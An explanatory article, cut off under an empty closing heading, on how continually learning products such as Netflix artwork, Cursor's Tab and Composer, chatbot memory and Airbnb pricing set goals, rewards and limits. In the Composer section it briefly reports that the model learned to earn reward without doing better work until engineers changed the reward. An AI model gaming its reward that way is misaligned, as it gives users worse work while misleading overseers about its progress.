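# Products that keep learning after sale: who sets their goals and ethical limits, and how they can be overseen

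## How does a product that keeps learning differ from a finished one?

A product that keeps learning changes its behaviour after sale because of what its users do. Video services, social media feeds, pricing tools and chatbots with a memory all work this way to some degree. A viewer who watches a season of a crime drama over a weekend opens the app on Monday to a different home screen, which no engineer chose. People choose what the product is for, how to measure its success and what it must never do. An algorithm makes the detailed choices within those bounds and keeps revising them.

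A finished product behaves as it did at release until its maker issues a new version. A pocket calculator is the clearest example, and most software is similar, except that new versions arrive often. This matters because laboratory tests and safety certificates rest on the assumption that the customer's unit behaves like the one tested. That assumption is weaker for a product with a learning loop, a cycle in which the product acts, records how users respond, and changes its later behaviour accordingly.

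### From separate stages to a loop

The contrast between finished products and those that keep learning comes from research on management and design. *Design in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Verganti, Vendraminelli and Iansiti, 2020) describes the older pattern as design, then make, then use. A team studied customers and settled on one solution for a whole segment, the company produced it at scale, and people bought it. Redesign was expensive, so firms put it off until they expected a new product to be worth more than it cost to design. Anything they learned in the meantime had to wait for the next model. Hotel chains followed this pattern, but put great effort into the design stage. Designers built full-size mock-ups of rooms in innovation labs, and Marriott and Hilton tried out ideas on guests in working hotels. The chains then froze the design and delivered it everywhere.

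In a learning loop, the stages merge. Software gathers data about one user and combines it with data about others, and an algorithm assembles what that user will see at the moment she requests it. Her response becomes data for the next round. With Airbnb's pricing tool, as Verganti and colleagues describe it, a host ticks a box and accepts a price range. From then on, the software sets the price within that range, based on how close the check-in date is, how many people are searching and clicking in the area, and how guests have reacted to earlier price changes. Airbnb's staff designed the loop that produces the prices rather than the individual prices, much as Netflix's staff built the loop that picks which image of a film each viewer sees.

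Design, delivery and use only partly overlap, though. Before any loop runs, people have thought up the service, decided which data to gather and set limits such as the host's price range.

The evidence for this comes from two case studies, Netflix and Airbnb, with some further material on Tesla and Microsoft. Verganti and colleagues chose the two main cases because they were at the frontier of AI, and drew heavily on the companies' own engineering blogs and on press reports. This evidence shows that some firms work this way, and roughly how, but not how common the practice is. It also doesn't support the paper's more enthusiastic claims, such as that the loop produces a better solution every time, because the case studies don't compare how users fare with and without a loop.

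The Tesla and Microsoft examples are less relevant than they seem. Tesla built a cabin camera into the Model 3 from 2017 but left it unused until 2019, when new software began using it to recognise occupants and adjust the seats and mirrors. Engineers wrote that behaviour and sent it out as an update, so the car did not learn it. The Microsoft material is about how the company reorganised its internal data and has little to do with any product that learns.

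### The basic terms, on a phone keyboard

A phone keyboard that suggests three words above the keys as its owner types is an example that can make the vocabulary easier to remember.

The *goal* is what the people responsible want the product to achieve, stated in ordinary words. For the keyboard, it is to help people write what they mean with less effort. No one can measure that directly, so the team picks a *metric*, a measured quantity for judging whether the product is meeting the goal, such as the share of suggestions that people tap. The learning algorithm also needs a *reward*, a number it receives for each action and tries to increase. The reward might be 1 when the owner taps a suggestion and 0 when she ignores it. The metric and the reward can be the same quantity, but the team could also reward taps and judge the keyboard by how fast people type.

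Either one is a *proxy* when it stands in for the goal but can diverge from it. For example, a keyboard that suggests "the" and "and" at every opportunity will get many taps but save hardly anyone any effort.

The *policy* is the learned rule that maps a situation to an action, here from the words so far to the three words on offer. It is often a set of probabilities, written π(a | s), the chance of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Learning means changing these probabilities so that the average reward goes up. In Verganti and colleagues' description of Netflix, the policy decides what appears on the screen, and the viewer's click is the reward.

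In a modern keyboard, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called *parameters*, or weights. Engineers save copies of the parameters during training, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*. Checkpoints let the team compare the March version of the keyboard with the June version, or go back to the March version if the June one works badly.

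An *ethical limit* is a rule about what the product may do or learn that holds even when breaking it would earn more reward. For example, the keyboard must never suggest a password or learn from what someone types into a password field. People might well tap a suggestion that completed their password, so reward alone would not keep passwords off the screen.

Over a year, the keyboard may gradually change from the version that testers examined, or its owner may change jobs and start writing about things the testers never tried. Engineers call either of these changes *drift*.

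### Four kinds of change that people confuse

Suppose the keyboard suggests different words in June than it did in May. This could have happened in four different ways, which people tend not to distinguish when they say that a product "learns".

The maker's engineers may have written an update that added a language or fixed a fault, and everybody received the same new version. Complaints from users may have prompted the change, but the engineers made it.

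The maker may instead have retrained the model on data from users. The company gathers taps from many phones over some weeks, trains a new model on them, checks it and sends it out. Users shape the new model, but the keyboard on each phone doesn't change between releases. How close this comes to a learning loop depends on how quickly the cycle repeats and how much people check along the way. The code editor Cursor, whose maker trains models on how programmers respond to the models' suggestions, is a borderline case.

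A third possibility is personal memory stored as text. The keyboard keeps a list of the names and odd spellings its owner uses, and the model, which is the same for every user, reads the list before making a suggestion. Deleting the list restores the original behaviour.

Finally, the parameters may have changed during use, without a new release. These changes aren't stored as entries that someone could read or delete, so the practical way to undo them is to restore an earlier checkpoint.

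A single exchange can involve more than one of these. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, from January 2026, describes someone at the counter of a tyre shop who asks the Gemini assistant for the licence plate of the family minivan. Gemini finds it in a picture in Google Photos. Google does not train the model directly on the photo, but it does train on things like the request and the reply, after steps to filter out or obscure personal data. Google says "we don't train our systems to learn your license plate number". A later model may get better at finding plates when people ask for them, but it would still have to look up the number.

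According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT has one switch for personal memory and another, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", that determines whether OpenAI may use a personal account's chats and remembered details to improve its models. If a user switches off memory for privacy but leaves the second switch on, OpenAI may still use their chats to improve its models. OpenAI does not train on content from business, enterprise and education workspaces by default.

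### Levels of continual learning

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues classify the ways an AI system can adapt after release by where the adaptation occurs. They distinguish the *model*, which turns inputs into outputs, from the *system*, which consists of one or more models, the interface and everything that connects them. Chatbots run on large language models, which read and produce text, and a conversation with a chatbot consists of turns within a session.

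- **Frozen.** Nothing carries over, even from one turn to the next. Each query stands alone.
- **In-context.** Information builds up over a session and affects later replies in it, then disappears when the session ends.
- **Storage-based.** The system can write to an external store and consult it in later sessions. The parameters stay fixed.
- **Parameter-based.** Experience during use changes the system's own parameters, and the change persists.

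One expression describes all four levels. Let *z* stand for everything the system carries forward, including earlier messages, memories and parameters. The reply to an input *x* is drawn from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*), and after each turn *z* may change according to the input, the output and any feedback. In a frozen system *z* keeps its starting value, so the same question gets the same spread of answers no matter who asks it or when. At the other levels the answer also depends on what happened before.

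Pacchiardi and colleagues count all three adaptive levels as continual learning. They exclude new releases by the maker and one-off fine-tuning (extra training that a user deliberately starts), because neither is continuous and autonomous. For products, it is more convenient to use the term somewhat more narrowly, for lasting change in response to experience during use, whether that change is in a text memory or in the parameters. This leaves out in-context adaptation, which ends with the session. Their scheme is a set of definitions in a position paper, so it should be judged by its usefulness rather than its truth. Real systems often combine levels.

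Products also differ in whose experience they learn from. In-context adaptation naturally applies to one user. A store or a set of parameters can also be kept for one user, or the maker can run a single one for everybody. If the keyboard learns separately on each phone, a thousand owners end up with a thousand slightly different keyboards, and a fault may show up on only one of them. If the learning is shared, there is one keyboard to examine, but what some owners type can change what strangers see.

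Medical software regulators use older terms for this distinction. A *locked* algorithm gives the same result for the same input until its maker changes it, while an *adaptive* one changes itself in use. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so for them "the same result" has to mean the same probabilities. A locked model can also be part of an adaptive system. The network is identical for everyone, but it reads a different memory for each user, so the product as a whole gives different answers to the same question over time.

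A product can change its output without learning. A fixed formula that calculates prices from current bookings, for example, can give a new price every day. Verganti and colleagues tend to conflate software that tailors an offer to each visit with a rule that improves over time. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the product works internally.

### Where products stood in December 2026

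The table gives the lasting kind of change in each product. The chatbots and agents also adapt in context within a session.

| Product | What changes through use | Level | Whose use counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with memory | A written profile and saved notes | Storage-based | The individual user's |
| Claude with memory | Short topic files | Storage-based | The individual user's, with a separate memory for each project |
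| Gemini with Personal Intelligence | Corrections the user asks it to remember | Storage-based | The individual user's |
| Codex on GPT-6 Astra | The agent's working notes | Storage-based | The work in hand |
| Dots | Preferences and working habits | Probably storage-based | The individual user's |
| Netflix artwork, Airbnb pricing (as described in 2020) | The rule that selects images or prices | Parameter-based | Many users' together, applied to each |

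ChatGPT's memory started in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the model wrote mostly when a user gave a clear cue such as "remember". A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and composes a memory from them unprompted. OpenAI calls this process dreaming and describes it in *Dreaming*. A much more capable version, which began to reach users in June 2026, can change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore" once the trip is over. The Decoder reported that the result is a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. The success rate for recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% with the 2025 one and 82.8% with the latest. Those gains came with new versions from OpenAI, whereas the contents of each profile change through use, so a user who finds that ChatGPT has got better at remembering could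 be noticing either kind of change.

Anthropic's assistant Claude keeps what it remembers in short files, each of which users can open, correct or delete, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. Claude now adds to these files during a conversation; the older system, which some enterprise customers still had in August 2026, rewrote a summary every 24 hours. Chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer pieces of work, share the same memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes these details and also the ethical limits on what Claude stores. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, religious beliefs or politics, though a user can switch that on. It does not store government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

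Text memory is easier to inspect than parameters, but it isn't completely open. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may leave things out. In both products, a memory can remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from, so the system can keep what it learned without the record of how it learned it.

Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, use the same method. InfoQ (2026) reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows when used with GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026. A context window is the text a model can take in at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat separate windows as separate sessions, so this still-experimental feature belongs at the storage-based level.

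Dots, personal agents that work around the clock for one user, are harder to place. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 2 December that they were now available to subscribers paying $20 a month. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, describes them as learning continually from feedback and picking up their user's preferences, ways of thinking and standards of work. That description would fit a model whose parameters change for each user. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), the agents run on the existing GPT-6 Astra model, each with its own cloud computer. Since each agent uses an existing model and has a private place to keep files, it seems much more likely to store what it learns than to change the model's parameters.

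Some makers of products other than chatbots and feeds now market features as "continual learning". Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec Software, which makes machine-vision software for industry, released a deep-learning feature in June 2026 for adapting to changing production environments. Whether such a feature is continual learning under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition depends on who starts each round of training. If an engineer at the factory does, it is fine-tuning, even if it is sold as continual learning.

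Most large language models still keep the same parameters between releases. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as already widely used, and changing weights after release as a subject of research. Overseers therefore have different controls for new models and for accumulated memory. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced Dots less than a day after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A company can delay a new model because it is released on a particular date, but an agent's memory of its user builds up gradually, without a release that the company could delay.

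## How does a product learn from the people who use it?

Netflix's artwork, the code editor Cursor and ChatGPT's memory all change as people use them, but by different mechanisms. Netflix counts how often each picture leads people to press play. Cursor's engineers have used programmers' responses to adjust a neural network, sometimes as often as several times a day. ChatGPT writes notes about its user and reads them later. The mechanism determines how soon a person's behaviour changes the product, who else that change affects, and how hard it is to see or undo what the product has learned.

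Netflix and Cursor both use *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. Text memory can work without rewards.

### Bandits and Netflix's artwork

Netflix has several pictures for each title but can show a member only one at a time. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by spending a coin on it. In the talk *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, Basilico (2018) treated each picture as a machine and a member's engagement with the title as the payout. Netflix's creative staff decide which pictures are available, and the software chooses among them.

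The system keeps two logs. One stores the picture it selected, the alternatives, the probability of that selection, and the facts about the member it used. The other stores whether the picture actually appeared on screen and whether the member played the title. Joining the two produces the rewards. The basic measure is the *take fraction*, the number of plays divided by the number of times the picture appeared. Basilico also listed abandoning a title as a bad outcome, which should count against a picture if members play the title and then quit.

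Netflix can't always tell which picture, if any, should get the reward. The member may have pressed play because Netflix recommended the right film, and might have done so with any artwork. If she saw one picture on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, either could have led her to press play.

Each time it shows a picture, the software also has to choose between *exploitation*, using the one with the best record so far, and *exploration*, trying another in case it is better. Verganti and colleagues compare this to walking down a mountain in fog. Looking for a better path delays the descent, but taking the first path may make the walk much longer.

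Suppose Netflix has two pictures for a new thriller. Picture A has appeared 20 times and drawn 6 clicks on "play", and picture B has appeared 5 times and drawn 1. Their take fractions are 30% and 20%, so a rule that only exploits would show A from now on. But five showings are very little evidence. If B's true rate were 40%, it would still get one click or none in five showings about a third of the time. Because the rule would never show B again, it would collect no data that could correct the mistake.

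A simple remedy is to pick a picture at random in a small share of cases, say 10%. With two pictures, B then gets 5% of the showings. Engineers call this rule *epsilon-greedy*, where epsilon is the small share. It is easy to build, but it keeps exploring at the same rate long after the answer is clear.

*Thompson sampling* explores more when the evidence is thin. For each picture the software keeps a probability distribution over its possible take fractions. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters that start at 1. Each click adds 1 to the first number, and each showing without a click adds 1 to the second:

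Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + clicks, β + showings without a click)

Picture A now has Beta(7, 15), a fairly narrow curve with a mean of 32%. Picture B has Beta(2, 5), a much wider curve with a mean of 29%. Whenever a member opens the page, the software draws one random number from each distribution and shows the picture with the higher number. B's number is often higher because its curve is wide.

| Clicks and showings for A | Clicks and showings for B | Chance that the next member sees B |
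|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 41% |
| 6 of 20 | 2 of 6 (the next showing of B gets a click) | 60% |
| 6 of 20 | 1 of 6 (it gets none) | 33% |
| 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 93% |

One click is enough to make B the favourite when the counts are this small. Once each option has been shown a hundred times, a single click hardly matters, and most of the exploring has stopped automatically.

Google engineers run almost exactly this procedure on a major short-video platform. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate bandit for each of billions of videos. When someone uploads a video without a thumbnail, software extracts a handful of candidate frames. The system records a 1 when a viewer visits the video and keeps watching and a 0 when a viewer skips it, and it updates the counts in near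 real time.

They chose Thompson sampling over *upper confidence bound*, a method that always shows the frame whose rate could plausibly be highest. On a busy platform, feedback arrives with a delay, and until it arrives, upper confidence bound shows every viewer the same frame. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each viewer, so it keeps trying several frames in the meantime. The team later used a model that scores image quality to give new videos a head start. For example, if frames of similar quality have succeeded 30% of the time and the engineers want that history to count as much as ten showings, a new frame starts at Beta(3, 7).

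Han and colleagues tested the system by randomly giving some users learned thumbnails and others the old default, a fixed frame from the middle of the video. Learning raised "satisfied" click-through by 1.72% and satisfied engagement by 3.23%. Satisfied click-through is a private composite measure that takes account of signs such as longer watching and likes. Choosing among the candidate frames at random lowered it by 0.86%, and a better-chosen fixed frame improved none of the metrics by more than 0.08%. The gain therefore came from learning from viewers' responses, not from variety or a better first guess. The case studies by Verganti and colleagues lacked this kind of comparison between a product with a learning loop and one without. The test shows only that people engaged more, by Google's own measures.

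Google's system pools counts from all viewers of a video and applies the same distributions to everyone. Netflix uses a *contextual* bandit, which also takes account of the member, the device and the page. Dezeen's *Netflix targets different film artworks to suit users’ viewing habits* retold Netflix's 2017 example of *Good Will Hunting*, for which the company picks artwork to match the genres and actors a member watches most. No single member sees a title often enough to produce useful counts, so a model learns from all members which kinds of picture work for which kinds of viewer.

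By August 2026, Netflix was doing much of this in advance. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company selects artwork once a day for the roughly 500 titles each profile is most likely to see. For other titles, members get the picture that does best overall. When a member opens the app, it only looks up a stored choice, so an evening's viewing cannot change the artwork before the next daily run.

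Netflix also chooses the picture at random for a small share of traffic and records the probability of each choice. Ordinary logs are misleading because the current policy shows the pictures it ranks highest far more often. Suppose 80 viewers in 100 see picture A and 24 of them play the title, while 20 see picture B and 8 of them play it. Judged by plays alone, A looks three times as good. Dividing each picture's plays by the probability of showing it estimates how many plays it would have drawn from all 100 viewers: 24/0.8 = 30 for A and 8/0.2 = 40 for B. Netflix uses this method, *inverse propensity scoring*, to compare a new model with the current one before trying it on members.

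The 2026 system also uses numerical descriptions of what each image contains. If a member tends to respond to pictures of a certain actor, the model can favour artwork showing that actor, even if nobody has clicked on it yet. Training examples count for more when they involve the kinds of interaction that Netflix associates with long-term satisfaction. In a trial against the previous models, the new one raised the company's main discovery metric by 0.127%, and by 0.233% during the launch of a redesigned television home screen. These figures measure the effect of an upgrade by Netflix's engineers, so they don't show how much the daily learning adds.

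### Policy gradients and Cursor's Tab

A bandit can keep a separate count for each of a few pictures, but not for every suggestion a code editor might make, because the possible suggestions are practically unlimited and the exact same situation hardly ever comes up twice. Cursor instead trained the network that writes the suggestions. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trained Tab on programmers' responses. The model ran whenever someone typed a character or moved the cursor, over 400 million times a day.

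Wrong suggestions interrupt people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot used a separate filter for this in 2022, according to an outside analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. The filter was a small statistical model that scored each suggestion using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the main model itself to avoid making poor suggestions.

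Its engineers did this through the reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Below that, staying silent gives a higher reward. A policy that maximises this reward will follow the 25% rule without anyone having to write it into the software.

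The same calculation works for any reward *a* for acceptance and −*b* for rejection:

*ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

If Cursor raised *b* from 0.25 to 0.5 and left *a* at 0.75, the threshold would become 0.5/1.25, or 40%, and programmers would see fewer suggestions. Doubling both numbers would leave the threshold unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. That ratio is the number of rejections one acceptance makes up for, which is three when *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.25. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

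The reward then has to change the network. A *policy gradient* is the direction in which to adjust the parameters so that the average reward rises fastest. In its standard form,

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

θ is the network's parameters, and J(θ) is the average reward they produce. R(s, a) is the reward for action *a* (a suggestion) in situation *s* (a point in someone's code), and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses that action. ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the adjustment that would make the action more likely. E is an average over what happens when the current policy runs. The algorithm makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward was negative, and averages these adjustments over many users.

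In a toy version, the model has a single parameter, which controls how often it shows a suggestion in a certain kind of situation. Suppose it currently does so half the time. With the usual S-shaped formula for turning a parameter into a probability, an acceptance pushes the parameter up by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and a rejection pushes it down by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. (In practice, the algorithm multiplies both by a small step size.) If users accept 40% of these suggestions, the average push is 0.4 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.125 = +0.075, and the model shows them more often. At 10% acceptance, the average is −0.075, and it shows them less often. At 25%, the pushes cancel out.

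When the model shows no suggestion, the reward is zero and the model doesn't change, so it learns nothing from the suggestions it withholds. This is the same problem as with picture B. The policy has to keep some randomness so that it occasionally shows a suggestion it would normally withhold.

Cursor needs fresh data because the average in the formula covers actions that the *current* policy takes. Engineers call data from those actions *on-policy*. After an update, the existing logs come from the previous model. The new model may write suggestions that the old one never made, and no programmer has yet accepted or rejected those. Cursor therefore released each new checkpoint to users, collected their responses, and used them for the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

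Other companies correct old data to get more use out of it, much as Netflix does. If the old policy took an action 20% of the time and the new one would take it 60% of the time, each recorded instance counts three times. The correction becomes unstable when the old policy took an action very rarely, since one lucky click could count hundreds of times, so engineers cap the weights. A live metric at YouTube worsened by 0.5% after the company loosened such a cap, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Meta cautiously trains its ad-auction bidding policy on past logs, because mistakes in live auctions cost money. A poor code suggestion only distracts a programmer for a moment, so experimenting on live users is much easier to justify.

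The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If both changes are relative and demand stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they made the comparison.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

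In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Coding models mostly learn in simulated environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Training on real sessions avoids the need to guess how people would respond.

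Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software turns these into reward signals. The training system then calculates how to adjust all the model's parameters and produces a new checkpoint. Cursor tests this checkpoint to check that nothing has become significantly worse, using tests that include CursorBench, its own benchmark of software engineering tasks. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and users' sessions with it supply the data for the next cycle. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release several checkpoints in a day.

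The large batches are necessary because the signal is noisy. A programmer may delete a good edit because the plan changed, or keep a bad one because nobody noticed the mistake. Jackson and colleagues also warn that training on data from an older checkpoint makes the model more likely to take a behavior past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, Composer learned to earn reward without doing better work, and the engineers had to correct the reward.

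Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are again the company's own figures, this time without sample sizes or margins of error. They are at least closer to what a programmer cares about than the accept rate, because programmers have usually given an edit more than a quick look if it stays in their code.

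The cycle depends on quick feedback. At the time, feedback came within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expected agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. There would then be fewer responses, but each would be more informative because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

Live training is only one way Composer has improved. Cursor attributed the gains in Composer 2.5, from May 2026, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the editor is now called Grok Build, though it keeps the software that connects its models to files and tools. Cursor described the five-hour cycle in March 2026, before these changes, and Grok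 Build may work differently.

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, ran a cleaner test of frequent updating. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the site's home page and is updated daily, with rewards based on clicks. In a ten-day A/B test, click-through was consistently higher with the daily updates than without them. The paper also reports a 10.31% rise in orders, but that comes from a separate thirty-day test of the whole system, so it can't all be credited to the daily updates.

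Products like Composer still seem unusual. In the production systems that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers, reinforcement learning controls one narrow component, such as a weight in a matching formula, and conventional software does the rest. By contrast, Composer's live training adjusts every parameter of the model that does the user's work.

### Learning by writing notes

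ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store information about a user without changing the model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for dinner ideas and mentions that she is vegetarian and usually cooks for four. During the conversation or later, the system saves a note such as "vegetarian, cooks for four" to her account. A week later, she asks in a new session what to do with a large pumpkin. The system includes the note in the model's input along with her question, and the model suggests a meatless dish for four.

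Only the text in *z*, the state that the system carries forward, has changed. In a bandit, the counts or the model that predicts clicks would change, and in Composer, the network's parameters would.

A short profile can be included in every conversation, but a large store is too big for that, so the system has to search it. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software looks for stored passages that seem relevant to the question and gives them to the model. A stored note has no effect if the search misses it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also count "agent skills", which are reusable instructions for a kind of task, as storage-based learning. For example, an agent that has worked out how a company formats its invoices can save the procedure and follow it next time.

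The model decides what to write down and how to use it later, relying on abilities it acquired during training and any instructions from its maker. This process doesn't require calculating a reward. Users give feedback in language, so if the user says she now eats fish, that one sentence is enough for the system to replace the old note. A bandit algorithm might need dozens of clicks to detect the same change, and it would have no record of the reason.

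Learning from single remarks also makes memory prone to error. A bandit averages over many people, so one accidental click soon loses its influence. But if the user once asked for a vegetarian menu for a guest and the system recorded her as a vegetarian, that mistake could affect every later recipe until someone corrected it.

Memory is also limited by what the model can already do. Notes can contain a programmer's conventions or the steps of a procedure, but the model must still be able to understand and follow them. When Cursor trains Composer on users' responses, it can in principle improve the model's underlying skill.

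### How the three mechanisms compare

| | Bandit (video thumbnails, Netflix artwork) | Policy gradient (Cursor) | Text memory (chatbots, agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Near real time at Google, daily at Netflix | About 2 hours per round for Tab, 5 for Composer | Later in the same conversation, or in a later one |
| Reach | Other viewers of the same video, or members with similar tastes | Everyone who uses the model | Usually one user |
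| Legibility | Simple counts are readable, personalised models much less so | Engineers have to test the model to see what changed | The user can usually read the notes |
| Reversal | Correct or reset the counts, or retrain the model | Restore an earlier checkpoint | Edit or delete the note |

The speeds in the table can be misleading because they don't show how much one person's behaviour counts. One remark to a chatbot can change every later answer that user gets. Cursor combines each rejected edit with billions of tokens of other data, so one rejection has almost no effect by itself, though the combined result reaches every user within hours.

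The simple bandit is surprisingly easy to inspect. An engineer can look up how often a frame has appeared and how many people watched, and can calculate exactly how likely the next viewer is to see it, but can't tell from the counts why people prefer that frame. Text memory is easier to understand, but its effects are harder to predict. Anyone can understand a note such as "prefers short answers", but nobody can tell from it which details the model will leave out of an answer about medication.

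The three also differ in how selectively people can undo what the product has learned. A user can delete one note and keep the rest. Google's system rebuilds each distribution from the recorded totals whenever a viewer arrives, so removing a batch of fake clicks from those totals would remove their effect on the choice of frame. Restoring an earlier Composer checkpoint would remove the unwanted habit, but also everything useful the model has learned since, and there is no practical way to subtract one user's contribution from the parameters.

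A change that has been undone may return if the loop keeps running. If engineers reset the counts for a misleading thumbnail and viewers keep clicking it, the bandit will soon favour it again. A model restored from a checkpoint can relearn the same behaviour from the next few batches of data. A deleted note can reappear if the system rereads old conversations and finds the same remark. To make the correction last, someone has to take the thumbnail out of the pool, change the reward, or tell the system not to store that kind of information.

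## Who sets the goals, and what is left to the algorithm?

The people who can make a lasting correction to a learning loop usually work for the company that runs it. Users and lawmakers have some influence, mostly over what the product may do rather than what it tries to achieve. Airbnb's automatic pricing is a good example because the company has described its method in detail and economists have studied whose interests it serves.

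### From company purpose to the price of one night

When Carla Pellicano joined Airbnb in late 2014 to lead its pricing team, hosts were complaining about too few bookings, not about their prices. Her team looked into what made guests book, found that price was one of the strongest factors, and set out to build a better pricing tool, as she recalls in Upstatement's *Launch Lessons with Carla Pellicano*. If the team had responded to the same complaint by working on photographs, it would have built a different product.

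Airbnb's earlier tool for suggesting prices was largely fixed. If staff set a premium for rooms on a river over rooms a block away, the tool applied it until somebody changed it by hand, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Secret of Airbnb’s Pricing Algorithm*. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes the two replacements Airbnb launched in 2015, which use the same learned model. Price Tips suggests a price that the host can accept, while Smart Pricing applies the suggestion automatically.

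The team then needed a metric, which was difficult because nobody knows the right price for a given night. Engineers first tried estimating demand at each price and choosing the price with the highest expected revenue. In live tests this often failed to maximise hosts' revenue, as Ye, Qian and colleagues (2018) report in *Customized regression model for Airbnb dynamic pricing*. They settled on two metrics that they could calculate from past nights:

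- *Price decrease recall* is the share of unbooked nights for which the model would have suggested less than the host asked. A tool that maximised only this would give rooms away.
- *Booking regret* measures how much money a host would have lost by following the model. For each booked night, the team takes the percentage by which the suggestion fell below the price the guest paid, or zero if it didn't, and then takes the median.

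Choosing the median is itself a judgment about whose losses matter. Suppose guests booked five nights at $100 each, and the model would have suggested $110, $100, $95, $60 and $50. The shortfalls are 0, 0, 5, 40 and 50%, so booking regret, the median shortfall, is 5%. If the last two suggestions had been $94, booking regret would still be 5%, although the average shortfall would drop from 19% to 3.4%.

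Airbnb's model learns by reducing a *loss*, a penalty that works like a reward with the sign reversed. If a guest booked the night at price *P*, suggestions between *P* and *c*₂*P* have no penalty. If nobody booked it, the penalty-free range is *c*₁*P* to *P*. Outside the range, the penalty is the distance to the nearest edge. Suppose, for illustration, that *c*₁ = 0.8, *c*₂ = 1.2 and the price is $100. A suggestion of $90 then has a penalty of 10 if the night was booked and none if it stayed empty. Lowering *c*₁ to 0.5 would remove the penalty for suggesting $50 on an empty night. The engineers' choice of *c*₁ therefore reflects how deep a discount they think a host should consider.

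A model that always repeated the host's own price would have a loss of zero, so the loss alone can't explain why the suggestions differ from that price. The engineers also chose a formula that multiplies the host's price by a factor based on the estimated chance of a booking and on local demand. For each of more than four million listings, training sets two numbers in that formula, which control how steeply the price responds and when the formula leaves the host's price unchanged. Training gives the most weight to recent bookings.

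Hosts determine which of the resulting prices can take effect. They set the price range and can switch the tool off for particular dates or stop using it at any time, according to Airbnb's *What is Smart Pricing?* (2023). When the tool launched, they also had to state whether they rented often or seldom, which affected the price, as Fortune (2015) reported. Lawmakers narrow the options further. Since September 2023, for example, New York has required hosts to be present during stays of under 30 days and has limited such stays to two guests, according to The Sling. The Sling also raises the question of whether rival hosts who share a pricing tool are fixing prices.

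| Link in the chain | In Airbnb's pricing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Bring guests and hosts together, for a fee | Executives |
| Goal | Help hosts set prices that guests will pay | Product managers |
| Metric | Price decrease recall and booking regret | Product managers and data scientists |
| Reward | The penalty-free ranges, set by *c*₁ and *c*₂ | Engineers |
| Permitted actions | Prices within the host's range, on dates the host leaves open | Hosts, within the law |
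| Policy | How strongly each listing's price responds to demand, and tonight's price | The algorithm |

### Whose goal is it?

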